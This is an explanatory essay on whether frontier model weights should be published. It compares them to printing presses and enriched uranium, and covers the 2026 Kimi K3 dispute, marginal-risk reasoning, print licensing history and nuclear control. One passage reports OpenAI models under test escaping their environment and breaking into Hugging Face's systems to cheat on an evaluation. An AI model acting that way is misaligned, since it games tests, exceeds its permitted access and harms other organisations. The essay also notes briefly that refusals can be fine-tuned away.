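# Should powerful AI models be spread widely or tightly controlled? Model weights compared with printing presses and enriched uranium

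## What does it mean to publish a model's weights, and why is it disputed?

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means they store the weights on machines they control and sell access to the models. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as open-weight models approach the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached so far. Some people compare weights to printing presses or encryption software, which strengthened ordinary people against those in power. Others compare them to enriched uranium, which governments guard because enough of it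 in the wrong hands can destroy a city.

### What the file contains

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It does this by turning the tokens into numbers, then multiplying and adding those numbers with its weights, layer after layer. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. That program is fairly short and often public. The weights account for nearly all the difference between a good model and a useless one.

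Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random numbers. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, let it guess the next token, and score the guess by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.10 scores 2.30 and a probability of 0.12 scores 2.12; lower is better. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the score would rise if that weight went up slightly, and each weight moves a small step the other way:

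new weight = old weight − step size × slope

After training on trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else. Further training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. At this stage developers also train the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. This tendency to refuse is stored in the same file as everything else the model has learned, and nothing protects it separately.

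Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). (News reports often call weights "parameters".) The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and download in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Publishing this file does not make a model "open source" as programmers use the term. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, point out that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B came with weights but without training code or data, whereas the developers of OLMo published all three. Licences can also add conditions. Moonshot requires a company that sells access to models, and whose revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.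 Such a licence binds firms that a court can reach but does little about anonymous downloaders.

### What a holder can and cannot do with it

Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately. No company sees the questions or answers, no one can cut off access, and the model stays the same until the holder changes it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this privacy and stability among the benefits of running a model locally, but also counts the privacy as a risk because it lets malicious users work unobserved.

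The holder can also fine-tune the model, continuing its training on new examples to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to teach the model its own record format, or a criminal to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning a large model can still take a lot of hardware. Solaiman and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024, needs about 405 gigabytes of memory to load in compressed form and 3.25 terabytes to fine-tune in full. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers alongside them. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced one program to run K3 and another to train it further, both available on launch day.

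Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. They can also copy the model in a looser sense through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. But distillation does not require the weights. Anyone who can ask a closed model enough questions can train another model on the answers, and so reproduce some of its ability. Half of the 2026 dispute was about distilling closed models.

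The file does not supply compute, the processing power needed to use it. K3 activates only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, but all 2.8 trillion have to be in fast memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips, though a user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, reported running K3 on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips in two servers. That setup produced about 17 tokens per second for a single request and about 147 per second across 54 simultaneous ones, which might be enough for an office but not for a public service. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of roughly $32,000 per H200. At that price, the 16 chips alone would cost about half a million dollars.

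Few individuals have that hardware, but they can rent the chips by the hour or pay a hosting company to run the model. Willison counted seven providers of K3 on one marketplace on the day the weights came out. Smaller open-weight models run on a personal computer. But training a successor to K3 from scratch requires the data, the code and a far larger cluster of chips, none of which the published file provides.

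### What a closed model's developer keeps

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service, so the developer can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, repair a faulty safeguard overnight or withdraw the model. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a disagreement with the White House over a security flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. No order to Moonshot could take K3 offline now, because other people have copies of its weights.

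Control by the developer can hinder honest users, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI models being tested with their safeguards switched off escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but was blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Both sides of the dispute cite the incident. For supporters of open weights, it shows that closed weights did not prevent a serious breach and that a defender can need a model nobody else controls. For opponents, it shows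 what a capable model can do without safeguards, which anyone can try to remove from an open-weight model.

### Marginal risk

The risk that matters when publishing a model is the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could do without it. Showing that a model could help a criminal is not enough to argue against publishing it, because the criminal may already have had help.

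Suppose that 100 criminal groups try to break into hospital networks each year and that 10 succeed, using search engines, existing hacking tools and the models already in circulation. A company publishes new weights, and the next year 13 succeed. If nothing else has changed, the marginal risk of the release is the 3 additional break-ins a year. If the groups could have reached an equally able closed model through stolen accounts, and this alone would have raised the number to 12, the marginal risk of publishing is 1. If hospitals also used the new weights to find and repair their own flaws, so that only 8 groups got in, the release prevented more harm than it caused.

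The calculation is simple, but people disagree about the baseline. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If there were ten break-ins to begin with, ten releases that each add one will double the total, even though each release looked nearly harmless when someone assessed it. And because nobody can take weights back, an estimate has to include whatever people later learn to do with them, which no test on release day can measure. There has been little evidence for either the harms or the benefits. Paris and colleagues, reviewing the research in 2025, noted that empirical work did not yet support some of the feared misuse, and that writers had carried over several of the claimed benefits from open-source software without checking that they held for AI.

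### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It admitted that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. How far it trails depends on the test. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 43.5 on a broad exam of expert questions, without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5. British and American government evaluators tested K3's cyber abilities before the weights came out and rated them significantly below those of other frontier models. Still, the UK's AI Security Institute had just estimated that earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and K3 looked like a further advance.

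On 20 July 2026, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that parts of the US government were again considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several in 2025, including an executive order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. They had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Colleagues who feared for innovation had blocked all of these measures. Axios's unnamed sources disagreed on whether the government would ban the models or only keep pressing American firms to stop using them. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

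By the end of that week officials had changed their argument. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", and that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. But Uren quotes someone in the closed camp, OpenAI's head of strategic futures Dean Ball, who doubted that distillation could account for K3's performance.

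The industry answered on Friday 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page letter to American policymakers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. Most press accounts say Nvidia led the letter, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

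*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends publishing weights on economic and security grounds. It argues that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong model without paying to train one, that many suppliers keep prices down, and that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked in to one provider. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in weights they can examine, and that a few closed models amount to "a small number of single points of failure". They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", widen access to compute, and address unlawful copying through targeted law without treating all distillation as theft. The paper does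 not mention China, although China prompted it.

OpenAI and Google were not among the signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on Friday, but both had signed by Monday. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The August version adds Amazon and SpaceX but does not list Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights appeared. In a post on Anthropic's site, he writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI stronger than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He says whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people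 will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He asks for three things instead. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should also deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

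The letter and the reply overlap more than the dispute suggests. The signatories and Amodei both accept that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, both want targeted laws against illicit copying, and neither side asks for a ban. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders over attackers, which Amodei doubts, especially in biology. They also disagree about timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before their weights are published. His post does not set out what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If failure blocks publication, and no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, mandatory testing could still come close to banning the most capable open-weight models.

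The White House framework that followed in August was voluntary and applied to closed models before release, but not to published models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported no Entity List action against the Chinese developers of open-weight models as of mid-October.

### Who gains from which answer

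Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality puts pressure on its prices. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that each additional model that creates demand for chips is good for Nvidia. Amodei's chip controls would reduce its sales in China. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that Nvidia does best when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately does not discuss Google. He finds other interests on the open side too, since Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and academics, including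 himself, depend on open weights for their research.

A company's commercial interest only roughly predicts its position. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first-day signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but three days later two of the largest sellers of closed models had signed. A motive is a reason to check a claim, and evidence can settle the claims here at least in part.

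### Six properties to test

The comparisons with printing presses and uranium each involve several claims, and something can resemble a press in one respect and uranium in another. The six questions below separate these claims. The set is specific to this reference, and neither side in the dispute uses it.

1. How cheaply can someone copy it? What counts is the cost of the second copy compared with the first. If copies cost almost nothing, any control has to work before the first one leaves.
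2. How scarce are its inputs? These include whatever a person needs to make the thing and whatever they need to use it. A government may be able to guard a rare input even when the thing itself is everywhere.
3. How easily can others detect it? An inspector might look for a hidden copy, for the place where someone makes it, or for signs of its use, and may succeed at one and fail at the others.
4. How bad is the worst single use? This asks about the damage one person or small group could do in one act. Average use can be benign, even admirable, and leave the answer unchanged.
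5. Is defence possible? A defence has to exist, the people at risk have to be able to afford it, and it has to arrive before the attack does.
6. Can anyone reverse the release? Recall, seizure and remote shutdown would all count.

The answers can't be added up into a score, because the importance of one depends on the others. A bread recipe can be copied for free and can't be recalled, but this worries no one because the recipe can't do serious harm. Being unable to recall something starts to matter when its worst use is grave and defence is slow. Amodei and the signatories disagree about how grave the worst use of model weights is and how slow defence would be.

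## In what ways are published weights like printing presses?

The comparison usually arrives as a single remark, but an argument lies behind it. It has four premises:

1. A general tool for producing and using knowledge does more good the more people hold it.
2. Rulers who license such a tool use the licence to protect themselves.
3. The best answer to the tool's harms is to punish the people who misuse it.
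4. Model weights are such a tool.

If all four premises are true, governments should leave developers free to publish weights and prosecute misuse afterwards. The first two are claims about history, and historians have tested parts of them. The third depends on punishment, which only helps if society can absorb the harm first and then find whoever did it.

### Who argues this

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave the fullest early version of this argument. Howard, who writes for fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or a model, won't be misused. A regulator who insists on guaranteed safety therefore has to let the public use only a narrow service, not the model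 itself, which gives the few companies with full access a large advantage. He expects rivals and governments to respond by training their own model, which he thought might cost $100 million, or stealing one. He also warns that the board that grants the licences becomes "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard argues that licensing would be unnecessary but bearable if AI progress stalls, while concentrating AI would be intolerable if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. But that same power would also make a single misuse worse. He answers that most people will use models to create and protect, and that their combined expertise will contain those who misuse them. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looks much weaker three years later.

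Howard barely mentions the printing press in the essay. His model is the Enlightenment, when education and the vote spread beyond an elite. Six weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made the historical claim that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

In 2024, alongside a release of Meta's Llama models, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared them to Linux, the free operating system that most of the world's web servers run. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had, and said they would be safer because so many outsiders could inspect them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, replied that Llama's users could not take the whole project in a new direction, as Linux programmers could, because they lacked the training data.

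Meta then wavered. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). His argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) was about the balance of power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same holds for cybersecurity and business.

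Yann LeCun, a researcher formerly at Meta, makes the comparison with the press most directly. In a speech at a United Nations conference, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he likened limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". His better argument is that a society needs many AI assistants for the same reason that it needs many newspapers. People increasingly get their information through these assistants, every assistant has biases, and a handful of American and Chinese companies make the leading ones.

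Others use feudalism as an analogy. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of an economy in which workers and small firms "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", although he is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last.

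American free-speech groups make this argument in legal terms. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) holds that the First Amendment covers AI much as it covers the press and the camera, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends chatbots' outputs as speech. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* adds that truth is more likely to emerge from a contest of ideas than from prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official permission before publication. Programmers made a related claim in the 1990s, when they printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. *The Once and Future Fable 5* replies that code may well be speech, but that this doesn't settle the case because governments already regulate a good deal of speech.

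### How fast print spread, and what it did

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had opened presses in 205 cities, though 40 of Europe's 100 largest still had none. Book prices fell by two-thirds over the same period, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011).

Dittmar also found that cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. To check whether printers had just chosen promising cities, he used distance from Mainz. In the early decades, a few men trained in Mainz spread the secrets of casting type, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The growth advantage held up under this check. When he used distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg instead, the effect was no longer statistically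 significant, as one would expect if it came from the link to Mainz. Printing probably helped cities grow because textbooks taught merchants' sons to calculate interest and exchange rates, and manuals spread double-entry bookkeeping.

There is good evidence that the press made books cheap and decent evidence that it helped particular cities. Its effect on whole economies is contested, and economists who have looked for a rise in overall productivity haven't found one. The largest claim, that the press produced the Enlightenment, is the hardest to test. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* credits advances in print with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. But the advances it cites came in the 18th century, some 300 years after Gutenberg, and many other things had changed by then.

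Defenders of open weights also tend to exaggerate how hard the authorities resisted the printing press. LeCun told an audience in Paris that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire both tried to resist it, according to The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Some clergymen were worried, and Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes an English vicar who warned that "printing will root us out". But Dittmar reports that scribes, princes and the Church did not oppose the press in its first fifty years. The Church's controls on what people printed came mostly later, with a general order for advance approval in 1515 and a Roman index of forbidden books in 1559. The Ottoman ban may never have existed. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story of the ban to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. When Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree on printing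 in 1727, it listed as many as ten benefits, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

### Licensing in England

England is a much better case for the second premise. In 1557 Queen Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books. This gave the guild a monopoly and let the Crown police the book trade without paying for it. Later decrees required a licence from church or state officials before publication. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, cut the number of master printers in London to twenty and the number of type founders to four.

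Parliament abolished that court in 1641, and for a while almost anyone could print. Two years later Parliament brought licensing back, this time to protect itself. John Milton attacked the new order in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued that the Inquisition had invented licensing, that it couldn't work unless the state also policed songs and conversation, and that a censor was no more likely than an author to be right. He also wrote that Truth and Falsehood should be left to "grapple", and that people needed to meet bad ideas in order to reject them.

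Milton accepted some limits on publishing, though. He would have let the state destroy harmful books after publication, he didn't extend his tolerance to Catholicism, and some years later he worked as a licenser himself. His position is close to the third premise, that people should be free to publish but can be punished afterward if the work is harmful.

Parliament ignored him. A new Licensing Act followed in 1662 and, after one interruption, lapsed for good in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it. The decisive objections were mostly practical ones about monopoly prices, delays at the customs house and intrusive searches. Printers soon opened shops outside London, and the capital had a daily newspaper by 1702. The state could still punish people for what they published, and in 1703 a court sent Daniel Defoe to the pillory for a pamphlet mocking the High Church party.

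This record supports the second premise fairly well. Successive governments with opposed politics all used licensing against their critics, and the guild used it against competitors. The record also shows that a country can stop requiring permission before publication and still enforce laws against what is published. But because the worst thing a licenser could fail to stop in 1695 was a harmful book, it can't show that licensing is wrong for every technology.

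### The harm that print carried

Bad books did matter. During the Reformation and the wars that followed, each side printed pamphlets showing the other as servants of the devil. In 1486 the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding, interrogating and convicting witches, and printers issued more than a dozen editions over the next few decades. European courts eventually executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft.

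How much of this was due to print is contested. The worst witch trials came between about 1560 and 1630, two or three generations after the *Malleus* first appeared. Spain had presses too, yet its courts executed comparatively few people for witchcraft, largely because the Inquisition there distrusted the evidence. Religious wars needed princes and armies, and Europe had fought them before Gutenberg. Print probably made the trials and wars worse, perhaps a lot worse, but witch-hunting manuals led to executions only when magistrates chose to follow them.

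FIRE answers that the press spread misinformation but also enabled the Enlightenment. That may be a fair verdict on five centuries, but it would have been little comfort to someone accused in 1600. A person deciding whether to publish weights has to consider how bad the first few decades might be, as well as the long-term outcome.

### Where the comparison fits

A file of weights is even cheaper to copy than a printed text. The press itself was not cheap to copy, because casting type took special alloys and skills that remained trade secrets until someone published a description in 1540. Weights can be copied like a text and then used like a machine to produce new writing or code on demand. This strengthens the first premise, because each copy is worth more, but it also makes control harder.

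Weights, like printing presses, can also be used for many purposes. The same press could print a prayer book, a ledger manual or a call to rebellion, and nobody could tell by inspecting it which it would print next. Howard's point about guaranteed safety is sound, and it rests on this generality.

Recalling published weights is about as hopeless as recalling a printed text. Officials could burn an edition, but a printer in another city could set the text again from one surviving copy. A press was easier to detect than a copy of some weights, which fits in a pocket, because a press was heavy and needed paper, ink and skilled workers. Even so, Puritan pamphleteers kept a secret press running for most of a year in 1588 and 1589 by moving it between houses. The hardware that runs a large model is the nearest modern equivalent of the physical press, and a government might count chips today as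 one counted type founders in 1637.

Licensing is perhaps the closest match between published weights and printing presses. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) describes OpenAI waiting for government approval of GPT-5.6 in June, shortly after the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the August framework voluntary "in name only" and notes that officials reportedly declined to publish it. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that a government able to hold back releases could pressure developers to build its version of the truth into their models.

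None of these accounts shows officials doing that. A tester who measures whether a model can break into a network also differs from a censor who reads for opinions. A licence based on such tests is narrower, and a court could check it against published test results. But Tudor licensing also had an accepted purpose, and it is difficult to hold a standard to its purpose when nobody outside government can read it. The historical worry therefore applies much more strongly to secret and discretionary licensing than to testing itself.

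### A press informs, a model can act

Print did harm only through its readers, who had to find a pamphlet, believe it and act on it. Any of them could refuse, as the Spanish inquisitors in effect did.

A language model that only answers questions is in much the same position. But developers now run models as agents. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces a command, the program carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next command. This can go on for hours. A person sets the goal, but nobody has to choose the steps or even see them. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) mentions at least three recent occasions when AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies.

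Howard anticipated this objection. He argues that models "don't do anything themselves" because they only turn some numbers into other numbers, so harm requires somebody to connect the model to something. He would therefore regulate use instead of development, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. A file on a disk does nothing by itself, but connecting a model to a command line takes only a short program, and a hospital is far more likely than a thief to follow a disclosure rule. Howard also infers that developing a model can't be harmful in itself. The Hugging Face intrusion casts doubt on this, since OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

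LeCun replies that language models are like the printing press after all, because they spread knowledge and don't generate it. He allows two exceptions, coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. But breaking into computers is largely a matter of coding. LeCun also describes near-future assistants as a staff that follows each of us around and that we manage. That description fits an agent better than a pamphlet, because a staff carries out orders.

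Zuckerberg accepts that models act but argues for spreading them anyway, so that many agents working for different people check each other. His example of lawyers works because a court gives each side a turn and a judge decides. But in a contest where one side needs only a single success and the other has to prevent them all, giving both the same tools won't produce equal results. Whether computer security is such a contest is partly an empirical question about attackers and defenders.

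The fourth premise is true of a model as a source of information but only partly true of a model as an agent, because an agent provides labour as well as knowledge. Wide access to labour may be an even greater benefit, especially to people who could never afford a staff, but we can't predict its effects from the history of print.

### If one misuse could kill many

Prosecuting Defoe made some sense as a policy because England could survive his pamphlet. The third premise fails if one person with a model could cause a pandemic, because punishment would not undo the harm and the threat of punishment might not deter that person. Biological weapons are the usual example of this problem, and defenders of open weights have several answers.

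One argument against restricting weights is that the evidence of danger is too thin. An AI Frontiers article argues that a risk estimate should depend on how confident we are in it, as well as on probability and consequence, and that in 2025 even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but discounting a risk because it is uncertain is more doubtful. An uncertain estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and for a catastrophe the high end matters. The article accepts that governments might require outside evaluation before release, which is more control than Milton would have accepted.

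Another answer is to guard the materials. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg expects physical components to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge, and he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. Howard makes a similar argument about benchtop machines that print DNA. Securing all of them would be a big job, he says, but much smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers. These are good proposals whether or not weights are published, but they help only if they are in place before a model makes them necessary, and publishing weights does nothing to put them in place.

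Alexander thinks small disasters will come before large ones. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in the non-state attacks he looked up is zero. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, he argues, and when someone kills two people instead of one, governments will panic and impose sweeping bans. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack in time to prompt those bans.

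Some arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Suppose attempts come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that models take *t* years to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous. The chance of getting no warning in that time is

e^(−*rt*)

With one attempt every five years and a gap of one year, *r* is 0.2, *t* is 1 and the chance of no warning is about 82%. Alexander replies that better tools will also tempt more people to try. If attempts rise to two a year, the chance falls to about 14%. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A warning also works only if people can tell that AI caused it. A ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave every earlier model in circulation, so the strategy is safe only if capability rises in small steps from one open release to the next.

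The industry letter of July 2026 asks for protections tied to demonstrated harms, and Zuckerberg promises to adjust if harmful examples emerge. Both positions rest on the same bet as Alexander's, but without stating the odds. The bet is a good one for most misuse, and free countries have treated print this way since 1695. For the rare misuse that kills many people at once, whether the bet is good depends on numbers that we can't get from the history of print.

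### Owning a press and reading a book

Few people owned a press. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) counts a little over 7,000 printing firms in more than 300 European cities between 1450 and 1600, on a continent of tens of millions of people. Starting a firm took capital. Gutenberg borrowed from a merchant, Johann Fust, with his equipment as security, and lost the press to him in court in 1455, according to The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment*.

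Printing presses benefited many people by giving them books to read. Thomas Platter, a poor Swiss boy born in 1499, attended a school where none of the teachers had a printed book, so the pupils wrote down texts from dictation. He later made rope in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and a printer. Access also depended on where people lived. Dittmar cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to central Spain that cost as much to transport and insure as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

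Taken literally, the comparison supports open weights less than the people who use it suppose. If most of the good from printing came from cheap reading, a cheap AI service might deliver most of the same good without published weights. Zuckerberg's own plan relies on such a service. He promises free versions for billions of people through Meta's service, while Muse Glimmer, the open model Meta released with his essay, is small enough to run on a personal computer. LeCun also compared the American order against Anthropic's models to banning the printing press, as TechCentral.ie reported, but those models were closed, so the order took away access to a service.

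Once Platter had paid for a Greek grammar, however, the printer had no way to watch him read it, change the text or take it back, whereas the developer of a closed model can do the equivalent of all three. Readers also had thousands of printers to choose from, in cities under rival rulers, so a work that one prince suppressed could appear in the next territory. The Stationers' monopoly was oppressive because it removed that choice, and it harmed readers in England even though hardly any of them wanted to own a press.

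On this reading, print was liberating partly because access was wide, but also because suppliers were independent of one another and readers kept what they bought. Several competing AI services could provide some of that independence, but they can't give users permanent access to a model without giving them the weights, or at least a contract that no government can override. Open weights provide permanent access and let many firms host the same model. But as Nobel and colleagues point out, users still depend on the original developer for the next model, much as early printers depended on men who had learned type-casting in Mainz.

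## In what ways are they like enriched uranium?

People who compare weights to enriched uranium usually have the worst misuse in mind. If a government sold uranium to everyone who asked and one buyer destroyed a city, the other buyers' legitimate uses would not make up for it. The comparison also has a practical basis. Physicists in many countries have understood the principle of the atomic bomb since 1945, yet only nine states have one, partly because the material is hard to make and governments guard it. If some part of AI is similarly hard to make and possible to guard, guarding it might keep the most dangerous systems in few hands. Judging whether weights are that part requires understanding how nuclear control works.

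### Why governments guard the material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. Most modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, and they need thousands because each one separates very little. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium-238, and a heavily shielded chemical plant then extracts it from the spent fuel.

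The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines this as roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more).

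A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If an enrichment plant leaves 3 kg of that in its waste, it recovers 4.1 kg from each tonne. One significant quantity therefore takes

25 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 6 tonnes

of natural uranium. Ten bombs take about sixty tonnes, because nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium, and a bomb that explodes uses up its material. Few countries have the plants, and large ones are difficult to hide. Inspectors can measure the material's radiation and find stray particles of it by wiping a cloth over a surface.

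### The plan of 1946

Before the IAEA existed, American officials considered a much stronger form of control. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants first looked for a way to let states run their own nuclear industries under inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

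The steps towards a power station and towards a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to judge what each operator intended. One enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that capable people would want such a job, and thought it might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

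Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of fissile material. States could keep small research reactors, medical tracers and some power reactors. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because if only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a "red light" and nobody has to prove what the ore was for.

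The scheme could work only if uranium was indispensable. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material". A good test for AI is likewise whether its key ingredient is hard to get, like uranium, or common, like clay.

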